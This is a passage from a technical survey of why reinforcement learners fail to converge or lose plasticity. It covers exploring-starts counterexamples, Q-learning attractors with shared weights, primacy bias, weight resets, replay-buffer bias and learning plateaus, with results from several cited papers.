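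The learner can therefore fail only by switching policies forever. This can happen because a Monte Carlo return measures how good an action is if the learner follows its current policy afterwards, so every switch changes the targets. The argument about shrinking errors used for Q-learning then no longer works. *Markov decision processes* (Delattre and Fournier, 2025) recovers a version of that argument for the first-visit method, but only when γ is below 1/2. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (Wang and Ross, 2020) proves convergence when the best policy never returns to the same state within an episode, as in blackjack.

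### A mistake that moves around a ring

Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, built an environment outside both these classes. It has three states in a ring. Moving earns 1 and takes the learner from state 1 to 2, 2 to 3, or 3 to 1. Staying earns nothing. After each action, the episode ends with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9, so on average the reward for each action counts 0.81 times as much as the reward for the one before. The best policy is always to move, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, from any state.

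The learner uses initial-visit updates. One episode in ten starts from a random state and action, so each of the six state-action pairs starts at least one episode in sixty on average. The other starts depend on the learner's current greedy policy.

Suppose this policy stays in state 1 and moves in states 2 and 3. Most episodes then start by moving from state 2 or 3. Moving from state 3 earns 1, but the learner then stays in state 1 and earns nothing more, so the estimate for moving from state 3 falls towards 1. When it drops below the estimate for staying, the learner also begins to stay in state 3. Episodes now mostly start by staying in state 1, and the estimate for that falls towards 0 until moving looks better. The learner has corrected its mistake in state 1 but now makes it in state 3. The same process shifts the mistake to state 2 and then back to state 1, which completes a cycle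 of six policies.

Noise often moves the learner out of this cycle, sometimes into the best policy. Yet 99.6 per cent of simulated runs settled with all six estimates at about 1.615, less than a third of the best policy's value. The other 0.4 per cent reached the best policy and stayed there.

### Why the learner leaves the best policy

The learner estimates the value of each state-action pair by averaging all the returns it has seen for that pair, so the nth return moves the estimate by 1/n of the gap between the two. In the cycle, the learner updates the moving actions more often than the staying ones, so each new return changes the estimates for moving by a smaller fraction of the gap.

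Suppose that in some state the learner has updated moving 2,000 times and staying 1,000 times, with both estimates near 1.615, when noise takes it to the best policy. Moving is now worth 5.26, and staying once before moving on is worth 4.26. Both estimates rise, but an update to moving adds about 3.65/2,000 = 0.0018, while an update to staying adds 2.65/1,000 = 0.0026. In this example, all state-action pairs start episodes equally often under the best policy, so the estimate for staying overtakes the estimate for moving, and the learner abandons the best policy. The failure results from the size and frequency of the updates together.

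Oliviers and Vinnicombe designed the starting rule to produce this cycle, so the example doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary tasks. A designer can avoid the cycle by starting episodes from all state-action pairs equally often and using the same step size for every pair, because Tsitsiklis (2002) proved convergence under those conditions. But the example is less contrived than an older one by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1996), in which episodes mostly started with the action that looked worse. In the ring, the better-looking action in each state starts at least as many episodes as the other, as expected of a learner that mostly exploits what it knows.

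### A repair by rescaling the steps

One remedy is to make the steps larger for actions that currently get fewer updates. The repaired learner divides its step size by g(a | s), the probability that an episode starting in state s begins with action a. If episodes starting in some state begin with moving 80 per cent of the time and with staying 20 per cent, each step for staying is four times as large as each step for moving. On average, both estimates then close the same share of their gaps. Averaging also gives larger steps to less-sampled actions, but those steps are based on how often the learner tried each action in the past, which may no longer match how often it tries them now.

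Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that the repaired initial-visit learner converges to the best policy with probability 1. Suppose first that there is no noise and the learner switches from action a to action b in some state. Before the switch, its estimate for a was at least as high as its estimate for b. Both estimates move the same fraction of the way toward the actions' returns under the current policy, so b can overtake a only if b's return is at least as high as a's. By a standard theorem, such switches never make the policy worse.

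With noise, the learner can still switch to a worse policy. But the proof shows that there is always at least a fixed positive probability that its next change is an improvement or, if it already has the best policy, that it keeps that policy forever. Because there are finitely many policies, a series of improvements long enough to reach the best one eventually occurs. This series may need as many steps as there are policies, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the learner leaves bad policies quickly.

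The repair is practical because the designer needs to know only how likely each first action is within a state, whereas an earlier remedy required the probability of every state-action pair. Oliviers and Vinnicombe note that chess has about 10⁴⁵ positions but only around ten legal moves in each. Their companion proof shows that a single step size is enough if, within each state, every action starts episodes equally often, even when some states start far more episodes than others.

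Other step-size rules can also make up for uneven starts. *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts* (2020) simulates a two-state environment. One form of the update converged only when episodes started equally often in both states, but others also converged with unequal starts.

### Thirteen states and a trillion steps

Sutton's remark was about the first-visit version with averaging, which is harder to analyse because the greedy policy also affects which pairs get updates. For this version, Oliviers and Vinnicombe found no similar failure in a ring of three states, a fragile failure with four, and a more robust one with five or more. They studied the ring of thirteen in detail. Moving still earns 1, but it now takes the learner to the next state with a probability of only about 0.51, and otherwise ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9999.

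They first removed the noise by replacing each return with its exact average and each update count with its expected value. For this version, they derived an endless cycle of 26 policies, with estimates that approach 1.97, while the best policy is worth 2.05. The gap matters more than its size suggests because every policy in the cycle stays forever in one or two of the thirteen states, where a learner earns nothing more.

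The evidence for the case with noise comes from simulation. Oliviers and Vinnicombe ran 40,000 learners for a billion steps each. Each learner started as if it had already averaged M returns for each staying action and about 2M for each moving action, with M between 3,000 and 12,000. The share that escaped was roughly (2,200/M)^5.4, which is about 19 per cent for M = 3,000 and 0.01 per cent for M = 12,000. They continued a representative sample of the trapped runs to a trillion steps, and none escaped. None of eight further runs that started with M = 100,000 escaped either.

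The trapped learners had the best policy in about 15 per cent of steps but never kept it. A larger M makes step sizes smaller from the start, so in this environment a learner with more accumulated experience is less likely to escape. Resetting the environment doesn't help, since every episode already begins with a reset. Erasing the averages and their counts would make the step sizes large again and might give the learner another chance to escape.

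The simulations can't rule out an escape after more than a trillion steps. Oliviers and Vinnicombe also searched for a starting rule and a success probability that made the cycle robust, so such an environment very probably exists, but the result doesn't show how common it is. Nobody has proved that rescaled steps fix the first-visit version.

### When situations share weights

A table needs an entry for each action in each state, which is impractical for a game as large as chess. Learners for large problems therefore compute their estimates from weights that many states share. In the simplest case, each estimate is a weighted sum of a few features of the state and action. Q-learning changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so an update in one state also changes the estimates in other states.

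Gopalan and Thoppe show how learning can go wrong in a problem with two states, two actions and two weights. They chose the first feature to equal the true return of each action under the best policy, so weights of (1, 0) reproduce the true returns exactly. The learner was a small version of DQN, a Q-learning system that learned to play Atari games, with the two weights replacing its neural network. It took a random action in 5 per cent of rounds.

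Three runs started from the same weights, whose greedy policy was already the best one. One run ended at the best policy and another at a worse one. The third kept switching between two other bad policies. The paper's rewards and transition probabilities imply these averages for the four possible policies without exploration.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Average reward per round | Outcome of learning |
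|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | Some runs settle here |
| 2 | 2 | −0.02 | Some runs settle here |
| 1 | 1 | −0.14 | Some runs alternate between this policy and the one below |
| 1 | 2 | −0.26 | Some runs alternate between this policy and the one above |

So a learner that starts with the best policy, explores throughout and can represent the true returns may still end up alternating between the two worst policies.

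### How an attractor forms

The two weights define a point on a plane. Two straight lines through the origin divide the plane into four wedges, and each wedge contains the weights that produce one greedy policy. For example, the learner follows the best policy when the first weight is positive and the second is between −0.19 and 0.86 times the first.

Inside a wedge, the greedy policy doesn't change, so the learner keeps collecting the same mix of data. Its average update then pulls the weights towards a fixed point, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the policy's landmark. If the landmark is inside the policy's own wedge, it is an attractor, so the learning rule pulls nearby weights towards it and keeps them there. The landmarks of the best policy, at (1, 0), and of the policy that always takes action 2, at about (0.23, −0.59), are each inside their own policy's wedge.

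Each of the other two policies has its landmark in the other's wedge, so whenever the weights cross the line between these wedges, the learning rule pushes them back. As the steps shrink, the weights converge to a point on the line, but the greedy policy keeps changing, which is called policy oscillation.

Runs from the same start can end differently because sampling is random. Early steps are large, and an unlucky series can move the weights into another wedge. The step size in the experiment was 2/n at update n, so later noise is less and less likely to move them back. Exploration continues at the same rate, but it doesn't remove the attractors.

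Gopalan and Thoppe's theorem applies to an idealised learner that draws its data from the long-run behaviour of its current policy. The experiment instead used a ten-item replay buffer, but its three outcomes match the attractors in the analysis.

Policy oscillation isn't always so harmful. Sutton described an earlier example in which the weights seemed to hover near a good policy, and he thought this could be perfectly satisfactory in practice.

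Tabular Q-learning has none of these false attractors. The policy affects how often each entry is updated, and therefore how fast it moves, but each entry still moves towards its own target. The largest error shrinks in every region, so only the true returns can attract the table. When entries share weights, training reaches a compromise between their errors, in which the most frequently encountered errors count most. Changing the policy changes the mix of data and therefore the compromise.

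### Starting again from other weights

If a problem has several attractors, a new run may reach a better one. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, therefore recommend keeping the best of several runs, as one can with an unreliable policy gradient. They construct another problem, with two states and two weights, where the learner can represent the true values but has two attractors. When they started 500 runs from a point chosen to be roughly balanced between the attractors, about half reached each one. The learner minimises costs, and by the paper's figures, the expected discounted cost from the first state is 2.92 under the best policy and 6.56 under the policy at the other attractor.

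Repeated runs don't always help. In a second example by Gopalan and Thoppe, again with two states and two actions, every starting point leads to the same attractor, and its greedy policy is the worst of the four. Resetting the weights would bring the learner back to it each time, so checking only whether different runs agreed would not reveal the problem.

### More exploration can help or harm

In Mehta and Meyn's two-attractor example, the learner mostly took the action that looked best and chose at random in only 0.1 per cent of rounds. When they raised the share of random actions, the bad solution gradually moved towards the best one. When all actions were random, only the best solution remained, and the learner's average updates led to it from every starting point. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains this success.

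They give a simpler example, with only one weight, in which completely random training causes the failure. Depending on the costs, the weight can grow without limit from some starting points, or the learner may have no solution to converge to. A policy that mostly takes the action that looks best keeps the weight bounded.

Random training can fail because the data come from one policy while the max in the update refers to another. Melo and colleagues prove that Q-learning with shared weights converges under a fixed exploring policy if the data represent the features of every possible greedy policy well enough. This requirement becomes stricter as γ approaches 1. If the features are equally large for all actions, it can hold only when γ is below about 0.71, and they expect practical problems to rarely meet it. Even when it is met, the theorem guarantees only that the weights converge, not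 that the resulting policy is good.

More recent results use a policy that adapts to the weights instead of a fixed one. According to *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the weights diverge mainly through a feedback loop in which estimation errors enlarge the weights, larger weights make the policy greedier, and a greedier policy exploits the errors. A policy that compensates for the size of the weights and always takes some actions at random prevents this. The weights then stay bounded, but they can still end up at a bad attractor, as in Mehta and Meyn's example with two solutions.

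### A good solution that the learner cannot reach

*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which more exploration creates a solution with the best policy, but Q-learning can't converge to it. The example has one state, one weight w, and γ = 0.99. The learner estimates the value of action 1 as 0.5w and the value of action 2 as w. Both rewards are negative, for example −1 for action 1 and −0.5 for action 2, which makes action 2 better.

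If the learner takes the worse-looking action in less than about 4 per cent of rounds, the only solution has a negative w. Action 1 then looks better, because 0.5w is greater than w. Q-learning converges to this solution, and so to the wrong action.

Above 4 per cent, a second solution appears, with a positive weight w that makes action 2 look better. At 10 per cent, the two solutions are at about w = −9.5 and w = 32. But the average update pushes w away from 32. If w is slightly lower, it falls back to −9.5, and if it is slightly higher, it grows without limit.

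The second solution ranks the actions correctly only because its estimates are badly wrong. It predicts a return of 32 for action 2, though every reward is negative and the true return is −50. With a single weight and these features, any negative estimates make action 1 look better, no matter how much data the learner has on action 2. Giving each action its own weight would make the problem tabular, and Q-learning could then find the better action with ordinary ε-greedy exploration.

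## Experiments with neural networks that keep their weights

Neural networks also share weights between situations, but they have far too many weights for anyone to map the attractors as Gopalan and Thoppe did for a learner with two weights. Researchers train networks for a long time and observe the results. Most of these experiments use simulated robots or video games, because a simulation makes it easy to repeat a run with new random weights.

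### Too many updates on too little data

In the experiment described earlier, Nikishin and colleagues did lasting damage to a learner by overtraining it on its first 100 data points. They call this the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience that harms later learning. Overfitting means matching the training data so closely that the network does badly on other data.

The learner was Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains two kinds of network. A critic estimates returns, much as Q-learning does, and an actor holds the policy, which training shifts towards actions with high estimated returns. SAC chooses actions partly at random, so the damaged learner was still exploring. A penalty on large weights, a common protection against overfitting, made almost no difference at any of the eleven strengths the researchers tried.

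Designers would not train a learner this way on purpose, but they often do a milder version of it when they raise the replay ratio, the number of updates per step in the environment, so that the learner learns more from each step. The table gives scores for SAC on ten simulated robot tasks with ten runs each, averaged over the middle half of the results. For the last column, the researchers replaced all of the networks' weights every 200,000 steps and kept the replay buffer.

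| Updates per step | Score without weight resets | Score with weight resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Without resets, more training on the same amount of experience makes the learner perform worse. With only one update per step, learners with resets seem to do worse than those without, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. If resets do hurt here, it may be because there is little overfitting to correct and relearning takes time.

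In another task, a learner had to swing up a pole on a cart and got a reward only when it succeeded. One run made no progress, although its buffer showed that it had reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its episodes. Exploration had already produced the data the learner needed, but the critic couldn't learn from it. With weight resets, the learner found a nearly optimal policy. The greedy learner that stays with option B has the opposite problem. It would use evidence about option A correctly, but it never collects any.

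Nikishin and colleagues also tested whether the learner had started with unlucky random weights. At each reset, they restored the layers' initial weights instead of drawing new ones. This worked almost as well, so the fault must have developed during training.

### Collapse in an unchanging task

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues turned two standard collections of labelled images, MNIST and ImageNet, into long sequences of tasks in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). Networks that kept their weights from one task to the next became worse at learning new tasks. The later version in *Nature*, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), reports that standard methods ended up learning no better than a shallow network, which has very few layers. The images did not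 depend on the networks' guesses, so networks can lose plasticity without the loop in which a bad policy collects bad data.

Reinforcement learners can have both problems. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues found that value learners lost the ability to learn good policies as they cycled through a series of Atari games (*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

Performance can collapse even when the task stays the same. In an experiment in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, PPO trained a simulated four-legged robot (an "ant") for 50 million steps to walk on ground with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so a buildup of old experience in a buffer cannot explain the collapse. But even in a fixed task,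 a learner's training data and the returns it tries to predict change whenever its policy does.

A penalty on large weights reduced the decline but kept the weights so small that the learner couldn't commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a few little-used units with new ones, worked better when the researchers combined it with a slight weight penalty. Without the penalty, its performance depended heavily on its settings.

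### How researchers measure plasticity

Falling performance alone doesn't prove a loss of plasticity, because a learner may also do badly for lack of good data. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, therefore test the network directly on a small artificial task, or probe:

1. Record the network's current outputs for a set of inputs.
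2. Add the sine of a random angle to each output, and use the results as targets.
3. Measure the average squared difference between outputs and targets, called the loss.
4. Make a fixed number of updates towards the targets and measure the loss again.

Plasticity is the share of the loss that the updates remove:

plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before.

The squared sine of a random angle averages 0.5, so the loss always starts near 0.5, however large the network's outputs are. If the updates reduce the loss to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. Plasticity can be negative if updates for some inputs undo progress on others. An earlier version of the probe (Lyle and colleagues, 2023) used targets unrelated to the shape of the network's current outputs, so the starting loss could vary during training and make measurements harder to compare.

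*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and Castro da Silva, 2026) uses performance in the task to measure plasticity, instead of a separate probe. It counts a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less than it would improve a fresh network. Designers care about task performance, but measuring it cannot distinguish lost plasticity from other causes of poor performance.

### Possible causes

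Researchers have found several changes in networks that have lost plasticity, including dormant units. A unit is an element of a network that combines its inputs and outputs a number. It is dormant if its average output is tiny compared with the rest of its layer. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, set the limit at a tenth of the layer's average. Many units output zero whenever their combined input is negative. If a unit does this for all the data, no error signal reaches its incoming weights, and ordinary training cannot revive it.

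Weights also tend to grow during training, so an update of a given size changes them proportionally less. Another symptom is falling feature rank, meaning that the units in a layer increasingly duplicate each other and give later layers fewer distinct signals to combine. In the ant experiment, most units became dormant and the rank dropped markedly.

A value learner's estimates can also grow without limit, as in some of the earlier examples with shared weights. Hussing and colleagues (2024) attribute the primacy bias to such divergence early in training, when the learner has tried few actions, rather than to overfitting. Divergence can also damage plasticity, because training on targets far from zero is especially harmful.

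In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues examine the loss surface, which gives a network's loss for each setting of its weights. They find that just before a network fails to learn a new task, the surface has lost most of its meaningful curvature at the weights where training on that task starts, so gradient descent has little effect.

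Nobody has established which of these changes cause the loss of plasticity. Maheshwari and colleagues cite work by Lyle and colleagues showing that, for any proposed sign of plasticity loss, one can construct cases where its correlation with the loss disappears or reverses.

### An ant on slippery ground

McCutcheon and colleagues ran a longer test with a version of the ant task called SlipperyAnt. Training lasted 400 million steps, and every 20 million steps the ground's friction changed to a random value between 0.02 and 2. The learner was PPO, which updated its weights using Adam, a widely used rule for turning gradients into weight changes. They ran each method 15 times, with a different random seed each time.

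They compared plain Adam with several ways of refreshing the network. Three existing methods (continual backpropagation, ReDo and ReGraMa) pick out units that contribute little and reset them fully, which means giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. Another, Shrink and Perturb, shrinks all weights slightly and adds noise. The researchers' own method, Calibrated Partial Resets, moves each unit only part of the way back to a fresh start. Every 1,000 updates, it replaces this fraction of the unit's weights:

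r = 0.015 × min(2 / (1 + e^(16(u − 1))), 1).

Here u is the unit's usefulness, measured by the average size of the gradients for its incoming weights and scaled so that the average in each layer is 1. At each reset, a unit with average or below-average usefulness moves 1.5 per cent of the way. A unit with a usefulness of 1.1 moves 0.5 per cent, and one with 1.5 moves about 0.001 per cent. If a unit stayed below average and training did not change its weights, 100 resets would remove about 78 per cent of each weight's old value. Restart schedules in regret theory instead discard everything at fixed intervals.

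The table gives each method's highest and final returns, again averaged over the middle half of the runs. The lowest possible return is about −2,000.

| Method | Peak return | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Partial Resets | 8,380 | 7,494 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| ReGraMa | 6,804 | 4,635 |
| ReDo | 6,459 | 3,883 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 7,812 | −341 |
| Plain Adam | 8,034 | −1,921 |

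Plain Adam learned one of the best policies of any method but ended with almost the worst possible return. The learner still chose its actions partly at random, and the environment reset at least every 1,000 steps, but neither prevented the decline. Full unit resets gave better final returns than plain Adam but lower peak returns. The reported spread implies that at least a quarter of the ReDo and ReGraMa runs ended close to the minimum return.

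McCutcheon and colleagues define a policy collapse as a fall of at least 8,000 from an earlier peak that lasts at least 4 million steps. Calibrated Partial Resets was the only method with no collapses in its 15 runs.

The choice of threshold matters because a run must reach about 6,000 before it can fall by 8,000, so a run that never learned much cannot count as a collapse. With a threshold of 4,000, Calibrated Partial Resets still had no collapses, while plain Adam and every method with full unit resets collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs. At 10,000, ReDo and ReGraMa had no collapses either, but their average peaks were too low for such a fall. Even plain Adam's average peak is only 9,955 above its average final return. The threshold of 4,000 is therefore the fairest for comparing methods with different peaks.

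### Why the partial resets worked

With plain Adam, the share of dormant units rose throughout training, and rose faster after 200 to 300 million steps, about when returns began to fall. Continual backpropagation kept this share almost flat, but some of its runs still collapsed, so keeping units active is not enough to prevent collapse.

McCutcheon and colleagues suspect that full resets cause some of the collapses. Replacing a unit all at once changes what the next layer receives, which can produce a sudden large gradient and a damaging update. Gradient size varied less with the partial method. They acknowledge that their measurements support this explanation but don't prove it.

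Very small partial resets restored too little plasticity, so performance gradually declined, while large ones erased useful structure and lowered peak performance. Any maximum between 1 and 5 per cent per reset prevented collapse. The method worked much worse when it treated all units alike, regardless of their usefulness.

Several features of the set-up made collapse more likely. The policy network had only 32 units in each hidden layer. The researchers also limited how much experience PPO collected before each round of updates, to imitate robots with little memory. With more experience per round, PPO with plain Adam collapsed later, and dormant units accumulated more slowly.

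The advantage of Calibrated Partial Resets varied by task. On ten robot-arm tasks trained separately for 2 million steps each, the methods performed about equally well, because training was too short for plain Adam to lose much plasticity. When a learner faced such tasks one after another, Calibrated Partial Resets had the best final score, 0.200. In that experiment it used a different optimizer, Muon, which scored 0.145 by itself. The methods that fully reset units also used Muon, and scored 0.155 (ReGraMa), 0.137 (ReDo) and 0.100 (continual backpropagation). Calibrated Partial Resets had a much larger lead in a sequence of three simplified Atari games, where it finished at 52.3, the next best method at 15.0 and plain Adam at 1.9. However, each method had only five runs there, and the results varied widely.

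### Noise and diverging value estimates

Simulated robots usually have perfect sensors. If the noise in observations averages to zero, a learner that learns equally from all its experience should eventually average it out, but one that overfits its first observations would not. Bordne and Biedenkapp reasoned that resetting the weights should therefore help more as noise increases.

One experiment trained SAC for a million steps on each of three simulated tasks, which were making a two-legged walker run, a four-legged robot run and a humanoid walk. It compared plain SAC with three variants. One reset all the networks every 200,000 steps, another used layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to keep them in a steady range, and the third did both. Each variant had five runs at each noise level and replay ratio.

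Resets helped on the two harder tasks, the four-legged robot and the humanoid, but not on the walker. Averaged over the tasks, the relative advantage of resets grew with observation noise, as predicted. When the noise was in the learner's actions, resets still helped, but their advantage did not grow with the noise. On the humanoid, resets stopped helping at the highest level of observation noise, where all four variants did about equally well.

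For the four-legged robot, most runs that did no better than random actions also showed a severe loss of plasticity, and more noise produced more such runs. For the humanoid, many runs failed after losing only a little plasticity, so something else must have caused those failures. In the walker task, noise increased plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that the noise stopped the learner from settling too early on a simple way of moving.

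The worst failure came from plain SAC's critic, whose value estimates for the four-legged robot grew enormously under heavy observation noise. Training never recovered. The humanoid's critic showed no comparable divergence, and the choice of method mattered less there. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy environments, keeping value estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early data. Without divergence, overfitting and plasticity loss tended to cause only gradual declines.

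Layer normalization mainly prevented divergence, and the networks still lost some plasticity. Adding it to resets made results worse at every level of observation noise. With resets alone, the drop in plasticity after each reset shrank until it was negligible. With both remedies, plasticity dropped after every reset, and the experiments don't show why.

### What the weights hold and what the buffer holds

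In all these SAC experiments, a weight reset erased the policy but left the replay buffer intact. Nikishin and colleagues compare the buffer to a model of the world. The buffer records what happened after each action, whatever policy chose that action, so a reset network can use it to learn a better policy than the one that collected the data.

How much of a network to reset depends on what it would have to relearn. In the robot tasks, where the learner received a short list of joint positions and speeds, resetting the whole network worked well. In Atari games, the earlier layers had learned to interpret the images, and the researchers got the best results by resetting only the last of five layers. Resetting all five clearly lowered scores.

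The temporary drop in performance after a reset could be dangerous for a real robot. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid it by training two networks. One acts while the other learns from the same experience and the shared buffer. At fixed intervals, the trained network takes over, and the other is reset and starts learning in the background. With one update per step, this method averaged a return of 618 over training on the running four-legged robot, against 568 for ordinary resets and 377 for plain SAC. On a two-legged runner called the cheetah, ordinary resets averaged 527, below plain SAC's 614, while the two-network method averaged 656.

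On the four-legged robot, returns fell when they cut the buffer from a million steps of experience to the latest 400,000. Returns also fell when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, even though most of the improvement comes in the first half of training. A developer who stops resetting a network because it already performs well may therefore see its performance decline later.

PPO has no buffer of past experience from which a fresh network could relearn. When Maheshwari and colleagues applied ordinary full resets to it in an ant task, performance collapsed after each one. Their two-network version achieved almost twice the return of plain PPO over 10 million steps, because the reset network learned from the acting network's experience before it took over. However, Maheshwari and colleagues cite *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash,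 2024), which showed that methods that preserve plasticity in learners with a buffer often don't help learners such as PPO.

### Old data after seven resets

The replay buffer that lets an agent relearn after a reset can also prolong its bias toward older data. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, trained SAC with full access to its past experience and ten updates per step. They reset it seven times, after 15,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 400,000, 600,000 and 800,000 steps. Every 100,000 steps, they measured how well the critic fitted each part of the buffer. Late in training, the critic's errors on the newest data rose sharply despite the resets, which they attribute to overfitting of the older data.

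They offer a simple calculation in support. Suppose the learner draws β items from the buffer after each step, all with equal probability. When the buffer holds n items, each has an expected β/n draws. Adding these up from step t to step N gives approximately

β × ln(N / t)

draws for the item from step t. In their set-up, β is 2,560. Over a million steps, the very first item gets about 36,800 draws, an item from the halfway point about 1,770, and an item from step 900,000 about 270.

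These totals overstate the imbalance that remains after a complete weight reset, because draws from before the reset trained weights that no longer exist. After a full reset at step 800,000, every older item is expected to be drawn about 570 more times by the end, whether it dates from step 1 or step 799,999, compared with 270 times for the item from step 900,000. So the newest data are still drawn less often, but the new weights are trained as much on the first experiences as on those from the middle of training.

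Kang and colleagues reduce the imbalance by making old data less likely to be drawn. Each item's sampling weight shrinks by 0.01 per cent per step until it reaches a tenth of its original value, after about 23,000 steps, and then stays there. Without this minimum, old data would almost never be drawn, which they found can harm performance, much as cutting the buffer did for Maheshwari and colleagues. After each reset, they also add new layers to the critic that the earliest data have not influenced.

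Together, the two changes raised final scores by 53 per cent on a walking humanoid and 27 per cent on a cheetah, compared with resets alone. An algorithm based on the same ideas matched or beat strong competing algorithms on most of 41 robot tasks. It also used a larger critic and a different underlying learning method, and the researchers ran only three seeds per task, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the old data.

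### A network that reads its own memory

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, report that a replay buffer can remove plasticity loss entirely, without any resets. They include the 100 most recent examples in every input to the network, along with the new case it has to judge, whereas a replay buffer usually supplies old items for training. The network is a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which is good at relating the parts of a long input.

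They tested it on three kinds of problem:

- predicting numbers while the underlying rule slowly changed, over 1,000 tasks
- recognising handwritten digits while the pixels were in a new scrambled order for each of 7,000 tasks
- estimating the values of states in 5,000 different chains of states

In each case, an ordinary network without the buffer got worse as the tasks went on, while the Transformer improved. On the digits, the Transformer had about 70,000 weights and the ordinary network had 8 million. In the number-prediction task, a plain network and a recurrent one, which reads its input item by item, did not benefit from the buffer and showed no clear signs of learning.

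Wang and colleagues conjecture that the Transformer learns a general procedure for working out the current task from the examples in its input. Its weights would then need little retraining when the task changes. If so, the method reduces the need for plasticity but may not preserve it. They did not compare the method with weight resets or any other earlier remedy.

The learner chose no actions in these problems. Even in the chains of states, it only predicted the rewards of a process it could not influence. A bad prediction never affected which examples came next, so the results don't show whether the method would get a learner out of a bad policy that keeps filling the buffer with bad examples.

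### What simulated robots can show

In a simulation, researchers can compare a failed network with a fresh one in the same world, which is rarely possible with a deployed system. Simulations also make very long runs practical. McCutcheon and colleagues completed each run of 400 million steps in about an hour by training 2,048 copies of the ant in parallel. A single robot taking 20 steps a second would need more than seven months.

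These experiments show that collapse happens under certain conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of how often learners fail in ordinary use. Nikishin and colleagues chose tasks that require a lot of training, and McCutcheon and colleagues describe SlipperyAnt as a stress test. The single-task runs on robot arms show that collapse can be absent under milder conditions.

A simulated robot that falls also begins the next episode on its feet, so these experiments don't test whether a learner would escape a trap. Friction changed on a fixed schedule regardless of the policy, whereas users may leave or change their habits in response to what a deployed system does. All the failures above are failures to earn reward, so these experiments provide no evidence about policies that earn high reward but do harm.

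### Simple policies on long plateaus

Some learners that appear stuck are still moving towards a better policy. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a network to move a mouse to cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In their main experiments, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse could start in any other cell.

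The network usually learned three policies in turn. It first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. It kept each of the first two policies for a long time, while regret hardly changed, and then switched quite suddenly. In some runs with other settings, it skipped the second policy.

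Elliott and colleagues explain the plateaus as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which depends on how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with almost the same regret shrinks as the allowed difference in regret gets smaller. A policy that many nearby settings produce has a low λ and counts as simple. Across 25 trained networks, the average estimates of λ for the three policies were about 28, 126 and 329.

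Their theory concerns an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it after each episode. Suppose one policy has a higher regret than another by δG, but its coefficient is lower by δλ. After n episodes, the learner favours the simpler policy as long as

δλ > δG × n / ln n.

The right-hand side grows with n, so the learner eventually switches from the simpler policy to the better one, but the switch takes longer when the improvement is smaller. With the estimates for the second and third policies, δλ is about 203. The switch would then come after about 20,000 episodes if the difference in regret were 0.1 per episode, and after about 250,000 if it were 0.01.

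Nobody has proved that networks trained by gradient descent follow this rule, and the episode counts above only illustrate the formula. The main theorem also requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state, which excludes many environments with random outcomes. But in the experiments, regret fell and estimated complexity rose at each switch, as predicted.

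A flat reward curve can therefore mean that the learner is on a temporary plateau or that it has lost its plasticity. More training eventually ended these plateaus but made the ants' collapse worse. Giving the learner's data to a fresh network might help tell the two apart, as it did for Nikishin and colleagues. A fresh network should quickly overtake one that has lost its plasticity, but would probably have to pass through the same simple policies as one that is only on a plateau.

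Elliott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that would have ended up with a policy of heading for the corner if training had stopped too early. They use it to illustrate how a simpler policy can keep a learner from reaching the one its designer intended. If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, further training on those episodes does not correct the policy, because heading for the corner already earns the maximum reward. The mistake appears only when someone puts the cheese elsewhere.

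## Experiments with language models trained by reinforcement

The networks in the previous experiments started from random weights. A language model starts reinforcement training with weights already trained on huge amounts of text, so it can often solve many of its training problems from the start. It can therefore get stuck either by never getting beyond what it could already do or by losing some of those abilities.

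### Sampled answers and a checker

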